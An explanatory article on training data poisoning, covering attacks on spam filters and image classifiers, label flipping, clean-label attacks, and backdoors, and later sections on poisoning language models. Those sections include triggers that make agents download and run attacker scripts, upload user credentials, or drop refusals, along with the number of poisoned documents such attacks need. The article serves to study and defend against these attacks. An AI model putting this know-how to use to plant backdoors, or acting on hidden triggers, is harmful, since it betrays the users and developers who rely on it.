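# Defending against training data poisoning and falling back to rule-based systems after an attack

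## Learned models, written rules and attacks on training data

Training data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples from which a statistical model learns. The attacker adds, alters or removes examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The model may perform badly in general, get one chosen case wrong, or fail only when its input contains a secret signal. Attackers have tried this on spam filters, a malware-scanning service and at least one public chatbot. An organisation that suspects such an attack can try to clean its data and repair the model. It can also temporarily replace the model with a system that follows written rules, as an expert group of the European Commission suggested in 2019 for AI systems that have problems.

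A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting numbers, called parameters, to examples. To build one that recognises spam, somebody collects a few thousand emails, labels each one as spam or legitimate, and runs a training procedure that adjusts the parameters until the model's answers match the labels as closely as possible. Nobody writes down what spam looks like. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the life of such a system into a training stage and a deployment stage, when the finished model receives new, unlabelled inputs.

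In a written rule, a person specifies a condition and a consequence, such as marking a message as suspicious if it offers a certain drug. The rule applies the same test to every message until somebody edits it. New emails don't change the rule, so an attacker who can only supply examples has no direct way to alter it.

### An email filter with two halves

SpamAssassin, the Apache Software Foundation's free mail filter, contains both a learned model and written rules. The rules are a long list of patterns, each with a score. The simplest kind, which SpamAssassin's *Writing and Testing New Rules* calls a body rule, searches the text of a message for a pattern and assigns the score if it finds a match. Other rules check the headers, such as one example in the documentation that catches senders whose addresses mix numbers with letters. The filter adds up the scores of all the rules that apply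 and, as SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* explains, declares the message spam if the total reaches a threshold, which is 5.0 by default. A message that matches rules worth 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 points scores 4.5 and gets through. The documentation calls 5.0 "quite aggressive" and suggests 8.0 or 10.0 for an internet provider with many customers.

The learned half keeps a database of tokens (words and word-like fragments) and records how often each has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. Suppose it has learned from 1,000 messages of each kind, and the word "refinance" occurred in 200 of the spam messages and 2 of the legitimate ones. If the two kinds of mail arrive in equal numbers, a new message containing that word has a 200/202, or about 99 percent, probability of being spam, based on that word alone. The real calculation is more elaborate and combines the most telling words in the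 message. When the result indicates spam, the learned half raises the message's spam score, according to SpamAssassin's *Bayes Introduction*. The written rules also contribute points to that score.

Everything the learned half does comes from those counts, including its unintended behavior. The manual for SpamAssassin's training command, *sa-learn*, warns that a user who trains on old spam and new legitimate mail will end up with a filter that treats an old date stamp as a sign of spam, a rule no sensible author would write. The manual also says the learned half is hard to explain to users. When a written pattern for "VIAGRA" wrongly matches a message, anyone can see why, but with the learned half "it's all probabilities".

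By default, the spam filter SpamAssassin trains its learned half on incoming mail that its written rules have already judged. The learned half does not train on its own verdicts, because experiments strongly indicated that this works badly. The written rules can also run without the learned half, which SpamAssassin ignores by default until it has been trained on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages. A rule can have four scores, one for each combination of the learned half and the filter's network lookups being on or off.

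### What counts as poisoning

Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. Removing examples is also data poisoning, because a missing message changes the counts just as a false one does. They treat model poisoning separately, as an attack that changes the parameters directly, for instance by publishing a ready-made model with a hidden fault for others to build on. Model poisoning can produce the same symptoms, but searching the training data may not reveal it.

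A spammer who misspells a word or pads an advertisement with harmless prose is usually attempting evasion rather than poisoning. The spammer leaves the filter unchanged and looks for a message that it will misclassify. Evasion happens at the deployment stage and need not be sophisticated. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had been uncertain about. They identified 100 as deliberate evasions, made with techniques such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

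Poisoning, unlike evasion, changes the model, but a single email can first evade a filter and later change it. An advertisement padded with harmless words has evaded the filter if it reaches the inbox. If the recipient then marks it as spam and the filter trains on it, the spam counts for those words rise, and the filter becomes slightly worse at recognising ordinary mail. That damage counts as poisoning only if the sender intended it. Written rules can also be evaded, since a misspelling can get past a written pattern just as it can get past a filter based on word counts.

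Prompt injection, a newer attack on large language models (the systems behind today's chatbots), can be confused with data poisoning. These models receive their instructions and the material they work on in one stream of text, so an attacker can hide an instruction in the material. This is called indirect prompt injection when the instruction is in a web page or document that the system fetches. The attack does not change the model's parameters, and new requests are no longer exposed to it once the document is deleted. A poisoned model, however, keeps its fault even after its owner deletes every poisoned example from the training set.

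Researchers use the unhelpful term "knowledge base poisoning" when an attacker slips a false document into the library that a chatbot consults before it answers, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation. Vassilev and colleagues describe one such attack, Phantom, that needs only a single document. They classify it as indirect prompt injection, which seems right because no training takes place. The same document would become a poisoned example if a developer later added it to a training set.

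Wrong labels also occur without an attacker. People mark newsletters they once signed up for as spam, or misfile a message in haste. SpamAssassin users can correct such a mistake by running the training command again with the right label, which makes the filter forget what it first learned from the message. The NIST taxonomy excludes flaws that cause failures outside adversarial use, so it doesn't cover honest mislabelling. But an honest mistake and an attack can look identical in the data, because label flipping, one of the simplest poisoning attacks, consists only of wrong labels. A capable attacker, unlike a careless user, picks the examples that will move the model furthest in the wanted direction. A single wrong label is therefore weak evidence of an attack. Correct labels are also weak evidence of safety, because attackers can craft poisoned examples whose labels look right to a reviewer.

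A model's accuracy can also fall because the world changes, which researchers call drift. Spammers move on to new products and phrases, and a filter that isn't retrained becomes less accurate, much as it might under attack, even though all its training examples were genuine when collected. The usual remedy is to retrain on recent data, but this gives an attacker a chance to poison that data. Vassilev and colleagues describe this risk in detectors that watch for attacks on industrial plants. Engineers often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because normal readings change over time. During retraining, an attacker can feed in signals that mimic those of corrupted sensors, so that the detector later misses a real attack.

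Vassilev and colleagues list three poisoning incidents from outside the laboratory, all involving systems that kept learning from what strangers sent them. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and took it down in less than a day, after users had taught it to produce offensive statements. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter. In the third incident, somebody submitted similar but not identical samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, to make it misclassify that family. Vassilev and colleagues describe poisoning as difficult to carry out in the real world, and three cases are few, but the list can include only attacks that somebody noticed.

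### What the attacker wants, controls and knows

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by whether they compromise availability, integrity or privacy. Poisoning mostly threatens availability and integrity, but it can also make it easier to infer facts about a model's training data.

In an availability attack, the attacker tries to make a system useless. If an email filter starts throwing out every tenth invoice, for example, its owner will soon switch it off. These attacks are usually detectable because they lower the model's accuracy on ordinary test data, which anyone monitoring it will notice.

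Targeted poisoning is harder to detect than general degradation because the attacker wants wrong answers on only one or a few inputs and wants everything else to work as before. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a firm that gets a rival's promotions sent to a customer's spam folder. The boundary between targeted poisoning and general degradation is not perfectly sharp. Vassilev and colleagues also include attacks on a whole subpopulation, meaning all inputs that share certain features. For the email filter, that might be all mail from one country. If little of the mail comes from there, the owner's overall accuracy figure might hardly change.

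A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned examples and shows only when the input contains a particular trigger. In the standard demonstration, retold by Cinà and colleagues, researchers put a yellow sticker on some of the stop signs in the training images and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The resulting classifier read ordinary stop signs correctly but misread those with a sticker. Tests on clean inputs therefore will not reveal a backdoor. In an email filter, the trigger could be an odd phrase that lets any message through. The attacker has to plant the poisoned examples and later put the trigger into a live input, and the NIST taxonomy notes that no other attack in the literature requires control of both training and test data. In a language model, a trigger phrase may serve as a universal jailbreak, a way past the developer's restrictions on the model's answers.

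How much of this an attacker can do depends on their access. Cinà and colleagues distinguish three situations: the victim trains a model from scratch on data gathered from outside, briefly trains a ready-made model further on such data (fine-tuning), or pays someone else to do the training. A dishonest outside trainer controls the whole process and only needs to deliver a model that passes the customer's accuracy test. A backdoor suits this situation much better than an attack that degrades the model's general performance, because the degraded model would fail the test.

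Someone who sends mail to a SpamAssassin user writes the message but does not choose its label, which comes from the recipient or, in automatic training, from the written rules. Vassilev and colleagues call attacks under this restriction clean-label poisoning and consider the restriction realistic wherever labelling is outside the attacker's control. It hinders attackers less than it seems to, because a sender can predict with some confidence how a recipient will label a blatant advertisement and choose the other words in it accordingly.

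Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they know everything about the system, including the training data. Researchers make this very strong assumption mainly to test defences against the worst case. In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing about the system but may be able to submit inputs and see the answers. Gray-box cases lie between these. For example, anyone can read SpamAssassin's code and standard rules, but a user's own mail and word counts are private. Such gaps in the attacker's knowledge give the victim only limited protection. Cinà and colleagues explain that an attacker can gather similar data, train a substitute model on it, find poisoned examples that work against the substitute, and use them on the real target.

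### What decides in the meantime

Suppose the owner of an email filter discovers that somebody has been feeding it crafted messages. Working out which messages they were and whether the word counts can recover will take time, and mail will keep arriving. During the investigation, the owner could leave the learned half of the filter running and accept the risk, or switch to another process, called the fallback. For the fallback, the owner could ask a person to sort the mail, deliver everything unsorted, or rely on the written rules alone.

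SpamAssassin's written rules are unusually convenient to fall back on because the filter already provides separate scores for when its learned half is off. A bank's fraud model has no equivalent unless someone has built one. Even in SpamAssassin, relying on the rules alone can reduce accuracy. According to its manual, the learned half can greatly reduce both the spam that gets through and the legitimate mail mistaken for spam.

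## How corrupted examples change what a model learns

To choose effective poisoned examples, an attacker has to work out in advance how the model will change when its owner trains on them. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, write this as an optimisation problem with two levels:

$$\max_{D_p}\; L_{\text{out}}(D_{\text{val}}, \theta') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta' = \arg\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{in}}(D \cup D_p,\, \theta)$$

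The part after "subject to" describes the owner's training. D is the clean training data, D_p is the set of poisoned examples, and D ∪ D_p is both together. θ is any setting of the model's parameters. L_in is the training loss, which grows as the model's answers on the training examples get worse, and "arg min" gives θ′, the setting that minimizes it. The first part describes the attacker, who chooses D_p to maximize L_out. L_out is the finished model's error on D_val, a set of clean examples that the attacker keeps to measure the damage.

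As written, the formula describes an availability attack. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimises the loss on one chosen input paired with the wrong answer they want. In both attacks, the owner trains the model to fit the poisoned data. Even a perfect training procedure would therefore give no protection, because the better it fits that data, the more reliably the attacker can predict the result.

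The formula is hard to solve exactly because every candidate set of poisoned examples leads to a different trained model. An attacker can calculate how the fit of a small model will shift, but *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) calls direct optimisation intractable for deep neural networks, which have many layers of parameters. The attacker would have to trace each change through the entire course of training. Many of the attacks below avoid that full calculation.

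### Moving one word's score

A word-counting email filter needs no such shortcut, because its training consists of counting. Suppose the filter is trained on 1,000 legitimate messages and 1,000 spam messages, and the name of a small supplier appears in one legitimate message and no spam. A word's spam score is its frequency in spam divided by the sum of its frequencies in spam and in legitimate mail, so the supplier's name has a score of 0.

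A rival now sends 20 advertisements that mention the supplier. The owner trains on them as spam, and they make up 1 percent of the 2,020 messages. The score becomes

$$\frac{20/1020}{20/1020 + 1/1000} \approx 0.95$$

Twenty messages have turned a word that indicated legitimate mail into strong evidence of spam. The owner labelled every one of them correctly.

The score moved so far because the word was rare. A common word that occurred in 300 of the legitimate messages and 100 of the spam messages would start with a score of 0.25, and the same 20 advertisements would raise it only to 0.28. Most names of people, firms and products are rare, and they also distinguish one correspondent's mail from another's.

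SpamBayes, an open-source filter that relies entirely on learned word scores, mixes each word's raw score with a prior guess, which counts for less as the filter sees the word more often. If the prior guess is 0.5 and carries the weight of one message, the supplier's name starts at 0.25 instead of 0 and ends at 0.93 instead of 0.95. This helps keep rare words from getting extreme scores by chance, but it barely slows the attack, because the attacker's 20 messages also outweigh the prior guess.

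### The attack on SpamBayes

A single word rarely determines how SpamBayes classifies a message, because the filter combines the scores of up to 150 of the most informative words into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, it treats a message as legitimate up to 0.15, as spam above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between. An attacker who wants to block legitimate mail therefore has to raise the spam scores of many words at once.

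Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) found in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that the best attack message against this filter contains every word that the victim's legitimate mail might contain. This is because adding a word to an attack message does not affect the scores of other words, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message containing it. An attacker who knows only the victim's language can approximate this message by sending a whole dictionary, which they call a dictionary attack.

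The researchers assumed that an organisation regularly retrains the filter on the mail it receives. They also assumed that the attacker could write the body of a message but not choose its headers, and that the organisation always labelled the attack messages as spam. They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 real messages, half of them spam, from a public collection of 92,189 based on the Enron corpus, and measured how it treated legitimate messages held back from training. One version of the attack used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups, which include slang and common misspellings.

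The Usenet version of the attack used 101 messages, about 1 percent of the training set, and made SpamBayes misclassify 36 percent of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues judged that the filter would be useless to most users at that error rate. If the victim then turns the filter off, the attacker benefits because ordinary spam reaches the inbox.

The 1 percent figure makes the attack look smaller than it was, as Nelson and colleagues point out. Each attack message contained tens of thousands of words, and at 2 percent of the messages, the Usenet version had added about 6.4 times as many tokens as the original training data contained. The researchers did not consider a user who inspects the training mail. Anyone who opened an attack message would probably notice that it was a word list.

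In their second, less conspicuous attack, called a focused attack, the attacker wants to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and fills the attack mail with words that message is likely to contain. The researchers tried this on 20 randomly chosen legitimate messages, with a training set of 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30 percent of the target's words, 300 attack messages changed the filter's classification of 60 percent of the targets. (The paper gives 300 as 16 percent of the training mail, but it is 6 percent of 5,000, so one of these figures must be wrong.) Partial guesses are enough because the spam scores of the guessed words rise a lot, while those of the target's other words fall only a little.

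SpamAssassin's learned component uses a similar method, but Nelson and colleagues did not measure how much the filter's hand-written rules would have limited the damage.

### Wrong labels

The attacks on SpamBayes left the labels correct. An attacker who also controls the labels can use label flipping, which works because training pushes the model towards whatever answer the label gives. The harm from a flipped label depends on where the example lies.

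Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, studied this effect in the support vector machine, a classifier whose behaviour is easy to calculate. It separates two classes with a boundary chosen to leave a wide margin on either side. Only examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it determine where it lies. A mislabelled example deep among the other class's examples is on the wrong side, so it pulls the boundary towards itself.

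In their attack, the attacker copies a real example and flips its label. The attacker then calculates which small change to the example would most increase the retrained model's error on a separate set of data, makes that change and retrains, repeating these steps until the error barely rises. This solves the two-level problem directly but approximately, and it is feasible because the boundary of a support vector machine shifts smoothly as one training example moves.

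The researchers tested the attack on images of handwritten digits, two digits at a time, with 100 training images. In the runs they present, adding a single image raised the error rate from between 2 and 5 percent to between 15 and 20 percent. Flipping the label alone, the starting point of each run, raised the error rate much less. The attack also changed the images in recognisable ways, such as straightening the lower stroke of a 7 labelled as a 1 so that the digit looked more like a 1.

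These results come from a very small training set and varied a good deal between repeated runs. Biggio and colleagues also assumed a white-box attacker who knew all the training data. Still, the experiment shows that the number of wrong labels is a poor guide to the harm. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports that Xiao and Eckert studied the same weakness but left the examples unchanged, and instead searched for the set of label flips that would cause the most errors.

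Deep networks lack this sharp division between examples that matter and those that don't, but they have enough parameters to fit false labels. Zhao and colleagues describe an experiment in which networks trained on completely random labels reached zero training error, then failed on new data. A model's owner therefore can't infer from low training error that the labels were correct. The survey also describes a later attack, FLIP, which planted a backdoor in image classifiers by changing about 2 percent of the labels and none of the images.

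### Correct labels and altered images

A reviewer who compares images with their labels can catch many flipped labels. Clean-label attacks avoid this check, and Geiping and colleagues showed how to make them work against large networks trained from scratch.

A neural network learns in small steps. At each step, the training procedure takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient, which is how the loss on those examples changes with each parameter. It then moves the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Every example in the batch contributes to that direction.

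Suppose an attacker wants the finished model to classify one particular photograph of an otter as a labrador. In a clean-label attack, they can't add that photograph to the training set with the label "labrador", which would train the model to make the mistake directly. Instead, they slightly alter the pixels of genuine labrador photographs so that their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction as the mislabelled otter's would. The owner sees correctly labelled labradors, but the training steps that fit these images also move the model towards misclassifying the otter.

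Geiping and colleagues prove that if the two directions stay sufficiently aligned and the steps are small enough, each step that reduces the owner's loss also reduces the attacker's. The first condition may not hold, because the attacker adjusts the images using one already trained model and cannot know every state that the owner's model will pass through. The researchers therefore measured the alignment during training. It turned negative on clean data, so ordinary training worked against the attacker, but it stayed positive on poisoned data.

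The main test used ImageNet, which contains over a million labelled photographs. The researchers altered 0.05 percent of the training images, changing no pixel by more than 8 brightness levels out of 255, and the attack succeeded against a newly trained network 80 percent of the time. Preparing the images took less than four hours on one graphics processor. An earlier clean-label method, Poison Frogs, makes the poisoned images resemble the target in the network's internal representation. It works when the owner only fine-tunes a finished model, but it succeeded in about 1 percent of trials when Geiping and colleagues used it against a comparable network trained from scratch on smaller images. Training from scratch changes the internal representation, so the resemblance disappears.

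The newer attack also has limits. Owners often shift, crop and mirror their training images at random to get more use out of them. In one test, this cut the attack's success rate from 100 to 32.5 percent, although the rate recovered to about 91 percent when the attacker allowed for such changes in preparing the images. In a standard comparison, images prepared on one type of network succeeded 45 percent of the time against the same type but 8 percent of the time against a quite different one. Preparing them on several types at once raised the 8 percent to 35 percent. In five runs against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose internals the researchers could not see, the false label was always among the model's top five guesses but came first only once.

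### Backdoors

The focused attack on SpamBayes and the attack with altered labradors both require the attacker to know the target in advance. A backdoor removes that requirement, but the attacker must put the trigger into the live input. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the stop-sign demonstration that Cinà and colleagues describe. It also explains why a network can learn a backdoor so easily.

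A backdoored model can be thought of as two networks side by side. One does the intended job, the other checks for the trigger, and a final stage gives the attacker's answer whenever the trigger is present. The attacker can't add a second network to a model whose design the owner has fixed, but a large network has spare capacity, and training on poisoned examples can make one set of parameters do both jobs. The two jobs rarely conflict, because the trigger is absent from clean examples. In the poisoned examples, the trigger always appears with the attacker's label, so training reinforces it as it would any other reliable cue.

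Gu and colleagues first tested this on handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the corner of the image as the trigger. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained on clean data, and the backdoored network gave the attacker's chosen answer on more than 99.9 percent of images with the trigger. They also tested a broader backdoor that raised every digit by one, and found filters in the first layer of those networks that responded specifically to the trigger.

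For traffic signs, the researchers used a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower as triggers. The model classified between 90 and 94 percent of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. The attack also worked outside the dataset. When the researchers put a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the model identified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

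The attacker in these experiments was a dishonest company that the owner had hired to train the network. It poisoned the data, but in some of the digit tests it also had to adjust the training settings, which someone who only contributes examples can't do. The poisoned share was also large. In one test, 10 percent of the digit data was enough. *BadNets* therefore shows what a network can learn from poisoned examples, but it provides much less evidence about what an outsider could achieve by contributing a few of them.

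### Why an accuracy test misses a backdoor

An accuracy test measures the share of correct answers on a sample of inputs. A backdoor changes the answers only on inputs with the trigger, so it can lower measured accuracy by at most the share of the sample that contains the trigger. If one test image in 10,000 contains the trigger by chance, accuracy falls by at most 0.01 percentage points. In the digit experiments, Gu and colleagues had checked that the corner pixel was dark in every clean image. None of those images contained the trigger, so testing on more images of the same kind would not have revealed the backdoor.

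A poisoned model can even score higher than a clean one in testing. Suppose an owner collects 10,000 images from the internet, 100 of them poisoned, and sets aside a random tenth for testing. The test set will contain about ten poisoned images with the attacker's labels. A backdoored model gives those labels and is marked correct, while a clean model is marked wrong for giving the true labels and scores about one percentage point lower.

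A backdoor can sometimes lower a model's accuracy on clean data, and the drop may be larger in one class than in the average. The traffic-sign model with the bomb trigger had an average accuracy of 87.1 percent on clean images, against 90.0 percent for the unpoisoned model. On clean speed-limit signs, its accuracy was 76.3 percent, against 88.3 percent. An owner with a reliable figure for comparison might have investigated the difference. The model with the flower trigger had a slightly higher average than the unpoisoned model.

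An accuracy test would also almost certainly miss the misclassified otter, since a single photograph will almost never be in the test set. But it would catch the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, as it does most availability attacks.

### From images to language models

Later researchers have mostly made triggers harder to see. Zhao and colleagues describe triggers hidden in faint noise or in the least significant digits of pixel values, and others that vary between images so that there is no repeated pattern to detect. Early attacks on text inserted a meaningless string such as "cf". *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these fixed triggers from ones that depend on a property of the text, such as its sentence structure. The planted behaviour can be equally abstract. For example, an attacker might want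 the answer to contain an insult, whatever its wording.

*SCOUT* (2025) presents three attacks whose triggers are ordinary medical vocabulary, so a reviewer who searches healthcare text for strange insertions would find nothing odd. As in the traffic-sign experiments, training links a feature of the input to the attacker's answer, but here the feature does not have to look out of place.

Language models also go through several kinds of training, and the loss in the owner's half of the formula differs between them. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text, so the answer is already in the text and there is no separate label to flip. In later fine-tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with suitable responses, so an attacker can supply a harmful response to a request that contains a trigger. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language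 Models* (2026) evaluates one such attack, meant to undo a model's safety training with 440 examples, 20 of which contain the trigger.

Developers may also show the model two responses to the same request and train it to favour the one that people preferred. If an attacker poisons these pairs, the model can learn the poisoned preferences in training but still often fail to produce the output the attacker wants. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a test with 10 percent of the pairs poisoned. Two models learned to favour the attacker's response in nearly all the poisoned pairs, but on new requests they produced the attacker's desired output in only 30 percent and 7 percent of cases. One possible explanation in the paper is that this training method teaches a model to rank one response above another, which does not necessarily make it likely to write the preferred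 one.

Later training does not reliably erase what a model learned earlier. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that behaviour planted during pre-training could persist through instruction training and training on human preferences. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes a similar result for a small model trained on poisoned examples of step-by-step reasoning. Further training on 10,000 mathematics preference examples reduced the attack's success rate, but the rate stayed above 50 percent, and the model's scores on ordinary benchmarks also fell.

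Larger models don't seem to be better protected either. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of poisoned preference data in which larger models were not inherently more resistant, and *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* cites another in which a 72-billion-parameter model learned backdoors much more easily than a 1.5-billion-parameter one. This fits the explanation in *BadNets*, since a model with more spare capacity has more room for a second rule alongside the intended one.

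## How much corrupted data an attacker needs and where it enters

Researchers measure the size of a poisoning attack either as a share of the training data or as a number of poisoned examples. Earlier experiments on language models assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share, such as 0.1 percent, which is 12 million tokens in a training set of 12 billion but 260 million in one of 260 billion. If success depends on the share, large models are safer, because few outsiders could get that much text into the data. But if a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough, a larger training set gives no protection and offers the attacker more places to hide them.

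Either measure can be the right one for a word-counting email filter. In the earlier example, 20 advertisements raised the raw spam score of a supplier's name from 0 to 0.95. If the owner had trained on ten times as much mail, with the name in ten legitimate messages instead of one, the same 20 advertisements would have raised the score only to 0.67, because the additional legitimate messages containing the name would have partly offset them.

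By contrast, an invented word that never occurs in clean mail has a raw score of 1 however much clean mail the owner has. After SpamBayes mixes in its prior guess, the score depends only on the number of advertisements, rising from 0.92 after five to 0.98 after 20. A backdoor's trigger is like the invented word, since clean examples rarely contain it. But neural networks don't learn by counting words, so this comparison only suggests what to expect from them.

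### The 250-document experiment

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned documents an attack needs by training 72 language models from scratch. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the data and ran each combination three times.

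The attack was meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. The researchers made each poisoned document by taking up to 1,000 characters from the start of an ordinary document, then adding the trigger and 400 to 900 tokens chosen at random from the whole vocabulary. They tested the finished models on 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end, and measured the perplexity of the text the models generated. Perplexity is higher when each token is harder to predict from the ones before it. Text was already visibly damaged when perplexity rose by 50.

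With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, while output without the trigger stayed coherent. The attack failed at every size with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent, less than a twentieth of that share, for the 13-billion-parameter model. According to charts Anthropic published with its account of the study, the backdoor in the two largest models began to appear after they had seen roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the full set contained 250 or 500.

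Souly and colleagues then tested a wider range of poisoning rates, from 0.1 to 5 percent, in a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. Success again followed the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many of them into the same training batch made each one less effective. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data, and a crowded batch uses many examples in one step.

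They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, when they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The following curve fits their results closely:

$$\text{success rate} \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-(0.86^{\beta})}$$

Here n is the size of the fine-tuning set and β is the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80 percent, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. This small increase is why the title calls the number "near-constant". Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit equally well, so this one is a poor guide outside the range they tested. In their experiments, training settings affected the number of poisoned examples needed far more than the amount of clean data did. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages, the number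 needed for 80 percent success ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters.

### Does the number hold for other attacks?

Gibberish is easy to teach and does little harm. Souly and colleagues measured it before the models were trained to be assistants. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models above 13 billion parameters or for more harmful behaviour. Several groups tested other behaviours in 2026, and the number of examples they needed varied greatly.

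*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the hardest test so far. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then turned each into an agent, a system that issues commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was designed to make the agent issue a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. The attacker could poison only the first stage of training, and the backdoor had to survive the three clean stages that followed. The researchers gave each model 32 attempts at every test request and counted the attack as successful if any attempt contained the command.

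The success rate was zero in all five runs with 250 poisoned documents, and between zero and 1.4 percent with 2,500. When poisoned text made up 0.1 percent of the data, or about 500,000 documents for the largest model, the rate in that model reached 92.7 percent if the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic". The rate was only 10.5 percent if the trigger was a rare string of symbols hidden in text that accompanied the request. The wording of the documents mattered just as much. The 92.7 percent came from ordinary prose that stated the rule as a fact, while sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour produced 3.2 percent.

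These results don't contradict the 250-document experiment, because the behaviour and the point of measurement were different. The documents were also much shorter, at about 200 tokens each, judging by the shares that Hu and colleagues give, compared with an average of 1,680 in the earlier study. Their 2,500 documents therefore contained about as much text as the original 250, but still had almost no effect. The runs also don't settle whether the share or the number of poisoned documents matters for this attack. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the success rate was 0.6 percent in the smallest model, 20.8 percent in the middle one and 0.8 percent in the largest, and each figure comes from a single run.

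In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) provide stronger support for measuring poisoned data by the number of examples. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent to upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, whatever the amount of clean data, and success became common at about 1,000. However, they varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues.

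The share of poisoned examples did matter for keeping the backdoor hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 successfully backdoored models uploaded credentials on at most 2 percent of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. An attacker who supplies too many poisoned examples may therefore produce a model that reveals the backdoor in ordinary testing.

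At the other extreme, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that 23 examples were enough to backdoor a 1.5-billion-parameter model reliably, and 15 or fewer were enough at 7 billion. It studied adapters, small sets of extra parameters that people train on top of a finished model, often with only a few hundred examples. Larger models are not always easier to backdoor. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a backdoor that made models misclassify text worked well at 1, 4, 7, 12 and 70 billion parameters but succeeded at most 15 percent of the time in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. That model was the most susceptible to a different backdoor, which removed its refusals.

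The figure of 250 therefore comes from testing one simple behaviour. The broader finding, that adding clean data does little to stop a backdoor, has held up better, at least in fine-tuning.

### When the share matters

An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general has no rare trigger to rely on. The poisoned text has to compete with all the clean text about the same things. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted different shares of the training data and compared each resulting model with a matching clean one. They found that the damage roughly followed

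$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

where ε is the poisoned share and Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. C and a are constants fitted to the results.

In the models Halder and colleagues trained, the exponent a was fractional and changed with model size and training time, so there is no fixed rate for converting a share of poisoned data into lost quality. They prove that a is generally 2 when the loss varies smoothly with ε. A well-trained model sits at a minimum of its loss, where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. If the poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, the loss rises in proportion to ε², so doubling the share quadruples the damage. The damage depends on the share in either case, and an availability attack on a web-scale model needs far more material than a backdoor does.

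### Where poisoned data gets in

Attackers may find it harder to get even one corrupted example into the training set than to write enough of them. Anthropic points out that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

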